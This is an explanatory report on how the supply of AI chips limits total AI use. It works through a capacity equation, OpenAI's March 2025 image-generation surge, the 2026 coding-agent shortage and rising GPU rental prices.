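# Inference Compute Capacity as a Ceiling on Total AI Activity

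## What inference capacity is and when it limits AI use

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce answers or actions. It happens on specialised chips in data centres, and every answer uses chip time, so a given stock of chips can produce only a limited amount of output in a day. Inference capacity is the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) that the chips can produce per second, for a given model and length of request. Demand for AI has at times exceeded this capacity, and capacity affects how fast AI can change the world.

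Some people expect that change to happen at human speed. If a person starts and checks every step, the work goes only as fast as that person can think of a task, type it in, read the response and decide whether to trust it, and nobody does these things much faster than they did ten years ago.

The checking may not last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users, where decisions come too quickly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the labour of AI systems grows with computing power and data, while people's ability to verify it depends on experience they build up slowly. Reviewers who fall behind may also keep approving work without really reviewing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and describes how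 repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

Even where people work with AI at human speed, there are so many of them that the combined change could still be very fast. ChatGPT alone has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. In a statement carried by CTV News, the company also said that people use its models more deeply as they gain confidence.

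One argument is that all AI users draw on the same chips. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the computing power. Software companies are used to growing that much at short notice, but Heim thinks a hundredfold rise in AI users tomorrow would go unserved. On this argument, the supply of chips limits total AI use however many users there are, but it is still unclear whether that limit is low enough to matter.

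### Tokens, context and agents

A token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, according to the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Users supply input tokens, and the model generates output tokens. Many models also generate hidden reasoning tokens as they work out an answer. These count as output, so a one-line answer can use far more chip time than its length suggests.

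The chips do this work in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes. First the model processes the whole input in parallel and stores a record of it in memory. Then it generates the output one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read both the model's parameters and the stored record from memory. Providers serve hundreds of users at once from the same rack of chips, so that each read of the parameters is shared among many users. But each user has a separate stored record, which the chips must read for that user alone.

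Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model must take into account when it writes the next token. A longer context requires more arithmetic and memory traffic for the same output, and each chip can serve fewer users. Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second in late 2025. The entire fortyfold range comes from varying the context between 8,000 and 128,000 input tokens.

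AI agents increase the amount of inference compute used per task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person prompting each step. Each step uses compute, and the context tends to grow as the agent works. In usage data cited by Epoch AI, the average query has around 6,000 input tokens, while the average agentic coding request has around 25,000. The difference is larger for whole tasks. In an earlier calculation, from October 2025, Epoch AI assumed about 4,000 tokens for a ChatGPT message and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which is as many as 25 to 250 chat messages use.

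Chips differ in speed, so adding them up requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

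H100-equivalents can mislead because they measure only arithmetic, while generating output also depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Tracking H100-equivalents alone would have missed more than half of the growth in agentic inference capacity.

### Why inference competes with training and research

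Companies also need chips to develop their models. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and researchers need more to test ideas that may never reach a product. Heim suggests that the useful division is between computing for research and development and computing for serving users.

OpenAI's spending shows the balance between inference and other uses shifting. In 2024 the company spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports. Inference was therefore a little under a third of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split of computing power, rather than spending. Heim, speaking in the spring of 2026, mentioned reports of about 60% for research and development. These figures measure slightly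 different things, but they all indicate that a large share of the chips is used for something other than answering users.

In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Epoch AI argues on theoretical grounds that companies should devote similar amounts of compute to training and inference, as long as they can trade one for the other without making the model worse. For example, a company can train a smaller model for longer, which takes more compute at the start and less each time someone uses the model.

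A company can change how it splits its chips between inference and research and training much faster than it can build a data centre. If it devotes half its chips to inference, it could roughly double what it serves by stopping all research and training. Doing so would mean giving up its next model, so this extra capacity is a reserve for emergencies.

### The capacity identity

All these quantities fit into one equation:

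**tasks per day = chips × share used for inference × tokens per chip per second × utilisation × 86,400 ÷ tokens per task**

The figure 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Tokens per chip per second is the speed at full load, for a given model and context length. Utilisation is the average fraction of that speed that the chips deliver over the day. It stays below 1 because demand drops at night and because real systems lose time to delays and imperfect software. For the ceiling, as opposed to current output, the right figure is the highest utilisation the company could sustain. The two token figures must both count either output alone or input and output together.

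Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and uses half of them for inference. If each of those chips can produce 2,000 output tokens per second and utilisation is 50%, the company produces 5 million tokens per second, or 432 billion per day. If the average task takes 1,000 output tokens, it can complete 432 million tasks a day.

Now suppose the company's customers turn to agents and the average task takes 10,000 tokens. With the same chips, the ceiling falls tenfold, to 43.2 million tasks a day. Moving every chip to inference would double capacity and perfect utilisation would double it again, but that fourfold gain wouldn't fully make up for the loss. In practice the fall would probably be steeper than tenfold, because longer tasks usually bring longer contexts, which also slow each chip.

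The equation holds by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its inputs, which can be rough. In its October 2025 calculation, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or around 480,000, for inference. It assumed that inference reached 5% to 30% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed, which gives some 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens daily. Epoch also estimated output from usage. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside developers, makes 20 trillion tokens. This is compatible with the first estimate, but that estimate spans a factor of ten.

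### Which limit binds

A ceiling matters only if use reaches it. Three things can hold AI use down, and actual use is the smallest of them:

**actual use = the minimum of (what people ask for at their own pace, what users will pay for, what the chips can serve)**

The smallest of these is the binding limit. Suppose the invented company has 20 million users and each wants to hand over ten tasks a day, for a total of 200 million. If the tasks are short, the chips can serve 432 million a day, so human pace is the binding limit and more than half of the capacity goes unused. If the tasks are ten times as long, the chips can serve only 43.2 million a day, about two per user, and the remaining requests wait or fail.

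Users' willingness to pay can also limit AI use. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a short task costs one cent and a long one ten cents. If users would buy only 30 million tasks a day at ten cents each, use would stop there and the chips would again have spare capacity.

Agents also loosen the first limit. A person can give an agent a one-sentence task that takes hours of chip time, so the number of tokens people request can rise a hundredfold while they read and type as before. Approving an agent's work without checking it has a similar effect, because people get through more approvals.

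Chips are the binding limit on AI use at a given moment if giving the provider more of them, with its prices and rules unchanged, would increase use. Otherwise, the extra chips would sit idle because something else is limiting use.

### Ceiling, price and throttle

When chips run short, users may see higher prices but rarely see the physical limit behind them. Epoch AI expects that if demand outgrows capacity, tokens from the largest models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper models. Prices would then be high because the chips were almost fully used, even though use would appear to be limited by what people were willing to pay.

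Heim's impression is that AI providers would currently rather limit everyone's use than raise prices. A flat monthly fee suits services where a heavy user costs little more than a light one, but Heim points out that ten times the AI use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Subscription plans therefore come with rate limits, which cap how much each user can use in a given period.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped selling its $200-a-month plan to new customers because demand for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, exceeded capacity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). It had done the same with its $20 plan in November 2023. Providers also rationed usage during the image-generation surge of March 2025 and the coding-agent shortage of 2026.

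A rate limit on its own does not prove a shortage. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons for having them: to prevent abuse, to stop one customer from crowding out others, and to manage the total load on the servers. Only the third concerns the overall ceiling. OpenAI's API returns error 429 when a customer exceeds a rate limit and error 503 when a model is temporarily overloaded, so a customer can get a 429 even when the chips have plenty of room. Customers can also pay for a reserved tier with more predictable capacity, which means OpenAI allocates capacity by price as well as by rationing.

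A throttle is a control that someone could use to deliberately slow total AI use by holding it below what the chips could serve. It may take the same form as rationing, even the same cap on tokens per minute. But lifting a throttle lets use rise, while lifting a cap that rations scarce capacity overloads the servers, so users get errors or delays instead.

### One provider's ceiling and the world's

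One AI provider can run out of capacity while others still have some to spare. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power, or somewhat more. If OpenAI alone limited use, many of the customers it turned away would go to competitors.

A single provider can also raise its ceiling by renting hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which runs large data centres for its own models, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Such deals can quickly relieve a shortage at one company, but they don't increase the total number of chips in the world.

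The world as a whole cannot add inference capacity by renting chips, as a single company can. Its capacity rises when manufacturers deliver more chips, engineers get more tokens out of each chip, or companies shift chips to inference from other work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that manufacturing can expand only as fast as the slowest step in a long supply chain, and that leaders at most of the major AI companies want more chips than they can get. Shortages across most major companies are better evidence of a general shortage than one company closing sign-ups, since a single company can run short because it underestimated its own demand.

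## The March 2025 image-generation surge and other launch-time limits

In the last week of March 2025, more people wanted to make images with ChatGPT than OpenAI could serve. They typed their requests by hand, one at a time, because OpenAI had not yet made its new image generator available through its API. The episode is therefore a good test of the idea that AI use at human pace stays below what the chips can handle.

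### The week of the surge

OpenAI released the generator on Tuesday 25 March. It ran on GPT-4o, which also handled ordinary chat, and replaced DALL·E, an older image generator, as ChatGPT's default. In its launch announcement, *Introductie van 4o-beeldgeneratie*, OpenAI promised access that day to free users as well as Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. It planned to start with the subscribers and add free users a little later the same day, according to *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which is based on interviews with two of the company's engineering heads.

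Subscribers alone sent far more requests than OpenAI had expected. Many were turning photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. On 26 March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that free users would have to wait "for awhile" (Engadget, *OpenAI delays rollout of ChatGPT's image generator to free users*).

After a short wait, OpenAI began gradually giving free users access to the image generator on 27 March. Traffic then rose much faster, especially in India, where film-style portraits of the prime minister and the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar circulated. The same day, Altman posted that "our GPUs are melting", referring to graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. He announced temporary rate limits while OpenAI made the generator more efficient, and promised free accounts three images a day "soon", as Nolan (2025) reported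 in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*. He gave no figure for subscribers, but some Plus users found they could make about five images an hour, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Viral Image Generator Is Now Available To Free Users*.

On Monday 31 March, Altman said that ChatGPT had added one million users in the past hour. After its launch in 2022, it had taken five days to add that many. Morris (2025), in *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*, also quotes Altman asking users to "please chill on generating images". That evening, US time, Altman announced that the image generator had reached all free users. When Stuff (2025) tried it with a new account, ChatGPT stopped after three images and offered a choice between a paid plan and waiting until the next day.

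In the feature's first week, more than 130 million users made over 700 million images, or about 1,160 a second, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). Orosz reports 100 million new users in that week, which may be too high because it would mean an average of nearly 600,000 sign-ups an hour, and Altman thought a million in one hour was extraordinary.

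The end of the shortage is harder to date. Orosz writes only that OpenAI went back to normal rate limits "shortly after the peak". Morris found the site operating normally on 1 April, but NDTV reported a post from the same day in which Altman told users to expect delayed releases and sometimes slow service. By 23 April OpenAI had enough capacity to offer the image model to developers. It also doubled Plus subscribers' limits on two of its reasoning models that day, according to *OpenAI doubles rate limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers* (2025). The worst of the shortage therefore lasted days, and the pressure had clearly eased within about four weeks.

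### Why images strained the system

GPT-4o builds a picture much as it writes text, using the parts it has already generated to predict the next. *New Image Generator for OpenAI API* contrasts this with diffusion, the more common method, which DALL·E 3 used and which refines the whole picture in steps. According to Orosz, GPT-4o first produces a grid of image tokens, which a decoder then turns into a picture over several passes. Asking for a small change repeats the same computation.

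OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of how much chip time a picture took. When OpenAI opened the model to developers, it charged $40 per million image output tokens, or about 7 cents for a square picture of medium quality, which implies about 1,750 tokens per picture. GPT-4o's text cost $10 per million output tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman*, so 7 cents would have bought 7,000 tokens of text, or more than 5,000 words. Prices don't track chip time exactly, but one medium-quality picture probably took as much as many ordinary chat replies combined.

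Each picture also occupied the hardware for a long time. OpenAI warned at launch that images often took up to a minute. If every picture in the first week had taken a full minute, some 70,000 would have been in progress at any moment on average, and more at busy times. The original software made this worse because it had to finish each picture in one go, occupying a GPU and its memory throughout, and could not restart a picture after an interruption.

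Between 30 March and 1 April, many people could not create an account or log in. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* traces those failures to an overloaded database. Users' apps kept retrying failed requests, which added to the traffic. More GPUs would not have helped anyone stuck at the sign-up page, so by the test in the previous section, the database was the binding limit for some of the people trying to join. Chips were still the binding limit on how many pictures existing users could make.

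### What a provider can do within days

OpenAI could not build a data centre in a week, so it had to manage with the chips it had or could borrow. The crudest remedy was to serve fewer requests, which it did by delaying the free tier, capping everyone's use and temporarily restricting traffic from some regions. These measures rationed the available capacity without adding to it, and paying customers got priority.

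A queue can increase output without any new chips, because it raises utilisation. Over several days and nights, OpenAI's engineers rewrote the generator so that free users' requests could wait when the load was high and run when the system had spare capacity. Free users waited longer for their pictures, but fewer of them got nothing. A queue only works if demand drops below capacity at some point in the day; otherwise it keeps growing and the provider must fall back on caps.

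OpenAI also moved chips from research to serving users, which raised the share used for inference. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the decision in a video that The Star's *Sam Altman’s cringe AI thirst trap says a lot about the future* (2025) dates to 17 December 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes him calling it "sacrificing the future for the present". Altman had said in May that OpenAI borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed down some features, as Okemwa reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. Neither said how many chips moved, but the reserve described in the previous section exists, and a company can draw on it within days.

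Reducing the compute needed per image is the most attractive option because it doesn't require limiting anyone's use, but large gains tend to take longer. During the surge, OpenAI's engineers worked overnight to fix inefficient database queries, which relieved the databases more than the GPUs. The next big improvement in the image model came in December 2025, when OpenAI released a version that could generate images up to four times faster, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI releases new image model*. That speedup may not reflect an equal saving in compute, because a provider can also shorten waits by using more chips per image.

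As a last resort, OpenAI looked for more hardware. On 1 April, Altman asked on X for anyone with "GPU capacity in 100k chunks" to call. The post may have been partly a joke, but it suggests that OpenAI could not get 100,000 chips from its usual suppliers that week.

### Earlier limits: GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI had faced launch-time shortages before. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it capped Plus subscribers' usage, said the cap would change with demand, and said it expected to be "severely capacity constrained" (AIwire, 2023). A subscriber complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Less than 40 requests for paid service is not acceptable. GPT-4* that the cap had fallen from 100 messages to 25. OpenAI confirmed the limit of 25 messages every three hours and warned of "significantly lower caps" in a ChatGPT notice that users copied into the thread *Are caps going up or down next week?*

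A limit of 25 messages in three hours allows about one every seven minutes, which a person typing at an ordinary speed could easily exceed. OpenAI doubled the limit to 50 in July 2023, according to Search Engine Journal, but paused Plus sign-ups that November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023) reported that the pause followed a surge in use after the company announced new features at its developer conference. When the cap stood at 40, a forum reply written on the company's behalf, in *You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4*, attributed it mainly to "compute scarcity". The reply acknowledged that some subscribers were willing to pay for a higher limit, so price was not what held down their use.

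GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, less than a month before the image generator. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs". Only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got it at first. Altman promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs and extend access to the $20 Plus plan the following week. On 4 March he said that OpenAI could have admitted every Plus subscriber at once, but only with a very low rate limit, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-4.5 delayed in surprise announcement* reported. OpenAI chose to admit them in stages instead.

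The provider finished the expansion the next day, sooner than it had expected, according to a post quoted by KOCPC. If the new GPUs arrived on schedule, this was close to a direct test of whether chips were the binding limit, because the provider added chips without changing the subscription price and more people used the model. Users found that they could send about 50 messages a week, or about seven a day, which suggests that chips were still scarce after the expansion.

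### What the surge proves about human pace

The 130 million people who tried the image generator made an average of just over five pictures each in the first week, or less than one a day. OpenAI ran short of capacity because so many people arrived within a few days and each picture took a lot of compute to generate. The pace at which people work limits how much one person can request, but it doesn't usefully limit total demand when a product can gain a million users in an hour. The shortage that led to the peak-hour limits of 2026 was different, because coding agents had greatly increased the amount of work each user could request.

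The surge shows that capacity fell short of what people wanted at no extra charge, but it is much less clear how far it fell short of what they would have paid for. Free users paid nothing for pictures, and subscribers paid the same monthly fee however many they made. Demand at a price of zero can exceed almost any supply. If OpenAI had charged everyone the 7 cents that it later charged developers for a medium picture, many people would probably not have bothered, and OpenAI might have had enough GPUs.

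The shortage was also limited to one company, which used only a small part of the world's AI computing power, and mainly to one feature. The old DALL·E generator stayed available inside ChatGPT, so users who had reached the limit could still make a picture, though perhaps a worse one. OpenAI also still had research chips that it could reassign. The world as a whole did not run out of capacity to generate images or run other AI at any point that week.

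Most of the blocked use seems to have been postponed. Free users waited less than a week for access. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models. That is over four times the total for the first week, although the newer figure includes images made through developers' software. OpenAI began rolling out the newly announced model to every tier at once, which it had tried and failed to do in March 2025.

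Some use probably disappeared for good. A Ghibli portrait is most fun while everyone else is posting one, and some people who could not sign up on 31 March may never have tried again. It is impossible to tell from later growth how many people this was, because new users would hide the loss. OpenAI's researchers also gave up computing time during the surge, so serving 700 million pictures slowed other development that spring. Altman warned on 1 April that new releases would be late.

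## The 2026 shortage: coding agents, usage limits and the search for more chips

Four months after the image surge, Anthropic faced a strain from a small number of very heavy users. The company makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and corrects software. On 28 July 2025 it announced that subscribers would have weekly limits from the following month, in addition to the existing limits that reset every five hours. It expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that some people ran Claude Code around the clock, and that one had used "tens of thousands" of dollars' worth on a $200 plan. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic also told subscribers by email that such use was affecting "system capacity for all".

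The weekly limits were far above what most people could use by working alongside the model. Subscribers on the $200 plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model. A week has 168 hours, so reaching that limit required running at least two sessions at once. The allowance for the larger Opus 4 was 24 to 40 hours, which one programmer could use up in a normal working week. The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025) notes that people with several sessions open would hit the limits sooner. Anyone who hit them could continue by paying Anthropic's ordinary per-token prices.

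### The spring of 2026

Demand for coding agents then rose sharply. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the company struggled to serve its new customers. In March the blogger Alderson found that Claude's website had been fully available for only 98.9% of the previous 30 days, leaving nearly eight hours when it was not. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Opus 4.6, temporarily withdrew three older models from Claude Code and switched off prompt suggestions. Alderson could not recall the company deliberately making its product worse before.

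Late that month, some of the heaviest users posted screenshots showing they had reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak times (8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*). Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including OpenClaw, a program for running agents, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

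OpenAI was short of chips too. On 24 March it announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, launched only the previous September. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used significant computing power and that every leading AI company did not have enough for both research and products. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. According to a report described by Gizmodo, Sora was losing $1 million a day, and OpenAI wanted the chips for a new model aimed at coding and business customers.

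The shortage was probably only part of the reason. A week earlier, OpenAI's head of applications had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users (Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026)). The app was also losing money and its audience was shrinking, so OpenAI might have dropped it even if it had had plenty of chips.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, gave the clearest public explanation of what had changed. On 20 April it paused new sign-ups for the Student, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot. It also tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro, the cheaper of the two paid plans. GitHub blamed long agent sessions running in parallel, which used far more computing power than it had designed the plans to support. A handful of requests could now cost GitHub more than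 a subscriber paid in a month.

The problem extended beyond American companies. In November 2025, Alibaba Cloud's chief executive said the company could not install servers as fast as customer demand was growing. When Alderson checked in March, the version of Alibaba's flagship model that the company hosted itself produced only about six tokens a second for the typical request, which suggests many users were competing for the same hardware.

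### Why agents use more than chat

In a chat, the model stops after each reply until the user has read it and typed another message. An agent starts its next step as soon as the last one ends, so it can run for hours while the user is asleep or in a meeting.

Each step also tends to take more computation than the one before, because the model has to take into account all the files it has opened, the commands it has run and the errors that came back. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 at each step. The model handles a total of about 3 million tokens over 50 steps and about 11 million over 100, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total. Providers can avoid much of the repeated arithmetic by storing a record of earlier text between steps, but the record takes up memory for as long as they keep it.

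One person can also run several agents at once, and an agent can start subagents to work on parts of a task. GitHub advised Copilot users near their limits to reduce their use of a command that does this.

Token counts for whole sessions are scarce. Epoch AI's range of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour-long software task is an estimate for one model. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, measured its own use at billions of tokens in seven days, at an average of about $5 per million (SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*). That total covers the whole firm, so it gives no average per session.

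At the same price, if Anthropic's heaviest user used $20,000 worth of tokens in a month, that would be roughly 4 billion tokens, or about 1,500 a second, day and night. Someone who sent 100 chat messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, would use 12 million tokens in a month. The agent user would then have needed as many tokens as more than 300 of these chat users.

A fairly small group of coding-agent users could cause a shortage. Alderson guessed from Claude Code's annualised revenue of $2.5 billion that it had about 2 million users, with a range of 1 million to 10 million depending on which plans they bought. By comparison, OpenAI's image generator had 130 million users in its first week. Alderson estimated that 1% to 2% of the world's knowledge workers were using coding agents, and doubted that the industry could serve much more than 5%.

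### What happened to the price of a GPU-hour

Many AI companies rent their chips by the hour, and rental prices are evidence of the shortage that doesn't come from the companies that were rationing their users. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

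In March, the H100's contract price was back to about its level in the second quarter of 2024. Most people in the industry had expected it to fall, as the prices of old chips normally do when better ones arrive.

Chips were scarcer than prices suggested, because firms that rent them out on demand, without a long contract, seldom change their prices. In SemiAnalysis's table of H100 rental prices, the on-demand range stayed at roughly $2.20 to $3.00 from October to January, and in February and March there was nothing left to rent. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis approached for a modest 64 chips had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

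Short-term prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose faster. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported a 48% increase in 60 days, to $4.08 an hour in mid-April. In another post, Tunguz reported that the price of one Blackwell chip more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95. These prices are too volatile to measure the shortage precisely, but they rose, as contract prices did. Because SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, it benefits when people worry about a shortage, so it's useful that other figures agree with its own.

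Besides agents, SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage to image and video generators and to AI companies that had just raised money and wanted to spend it on chips. A sharp rise in memory prices also made servers more expensive, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations as demand was climbing.

### Colossus 1

Anthropic got extra capacity most quickly from a competitor. On 6 May 2026 it announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic said this would give it, within the month, over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX could spare them because it had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, as Musk explained in a post quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

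The same day, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for its Pro, Max and Team plans and for companies that paid per seat. It also stopped reducing limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers and raised the limits for developers who used Opus through its API. The changes took effect immediately, although some of the chips may not have arrived until later in the month. Anthropic credited its other recent computing deals as well as this one.

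The deal probably increased the world's inference capacity without adding to the total number of chips. SpaceX had used Colossus 1 for training, and Anthropic said the new capacity would directly benefit its subscribers.

Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to a SpaceX prospectus cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to around 300,000 H100s. If the rent covered only that site, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than twice the contract price in March. The true figure is lower because the deal also includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium. Anthropic kept renting more, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's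 stock-market filing that by October its SpaceX deals were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

### What the extra chips cost

Anthropic updated that filing on 2 November with its results for the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

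Expensive chips reduced Anthropic's profits but did not by themselves cause its operating loss. The company also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and without them it would have made an operating profit. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%.

Anthropic's longer-term spending commitments are much larger, at about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is around 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Part of the money will go to data centres that Anthropic leases for its own use, which it expects will replace the costly short-term capacity.

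Commitments of this size are a gamble on future demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for the chips whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. This risk helps explain why the company ran short, since a company that orders cautiously will sometimes have too few chips even if it could have afforded more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that losing some customers for a while is better than going bankrupt after overestimating demand.

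### Where limits stood in autumn 2026

On 13 May, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% in a temporary promotion that it repeatedly extended, and it later reversed part of the increase. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gave the end date as 19 July, and a later version of the page changed it to 19 August. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, paddo (2026) counted four end dates in all.

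On 29 August Anthropic announced a permanent 25% increase in usage limits from 14 September. In the same thread, quoted by Reece (2026), it acknowledged that this was 17% less than subscribers were getting at the time. The two figures use different baselines. If the standard limit before May was 100, the promotion raised it to 150 and the new limit is 125, which is less than subscribers had over the summer but more than they had in the spring.

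At the end of October, Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan, now called Ultra. Weekly limits and prices stayed the same (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). GitHub had begun reopening Copilot sign-ups in June and let customers pay for use beyond their plan (GitHub, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026).

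Chips remained expensive, though. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median listed price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation in November, against $1.60 for the generation that includes the H100. The worst shortage in the spring had been at Anthropic, but by September OpenAI had stopped selling its own $200 plan to new customers because too many people wanted GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether the subscriptions were simply too cheap

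A rival explanation for all these limits is that companies had enough chips but had set the wrong price. They had sold unlimited or nearly unlimited use for a fixed monthly fee. Agents made some customers very expensive to serve, and on this view the companies cut them off to save money.

Much of the evidence fits this view. In 2025 Anthropic offered extra usage at its per-token prices to anyone who reached a weekly limit, so it evidently had some capacity for customers who paid full price. Its block on OpenClaw, like the weekly limits, applied to flat-rate subscriptions. In April 2026 Anthropic briefly seemed about to require $100 a month for Claude Code, but it had dropped the plan by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it. The Next Web's *GitHub freezes new Copilot sign-ups as agentic AI breaks the economics* takes this view of Copilot. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change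 The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI use as still partly subsidised.

GitHub says it has session limits mainly to prevent overload at busy times, and that it introduced weekly limits to control long-running requests that had become too expensive. If the same is true of Anthropic, it set weekly limits largely to control costs, and used the five-hour limits and the peak-hour reduction to ration scarce chips. This would fit Anthropic's later decision to relax the five-hour limits much more than the weekly ones once it had more hardware.

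Price alone can't explain the peak-hour reduction, because a provider that only wanted to stop losing money on heavy users would have no reason to treat 10 in the morning differently from 10 at night. It also can't explain why developers who paid for every token got higher limits on the day of the Colossus announcement. Anthropic then spent months renting chips at prices that hurt its margins, which would have made little sense if its only problem had been a subscription priced too low. Feedbagel's *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* also quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, as saying that her company was giving up projects because it lacked computing power.

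Rental prices are good evidence of a real shortage because the companies renting GPUs pay for every hour. But underpriced subscriptions also affect these prices, because an AI company that sells agent use below cost needs more chips to serve it, which pushes up rents for everyone else.

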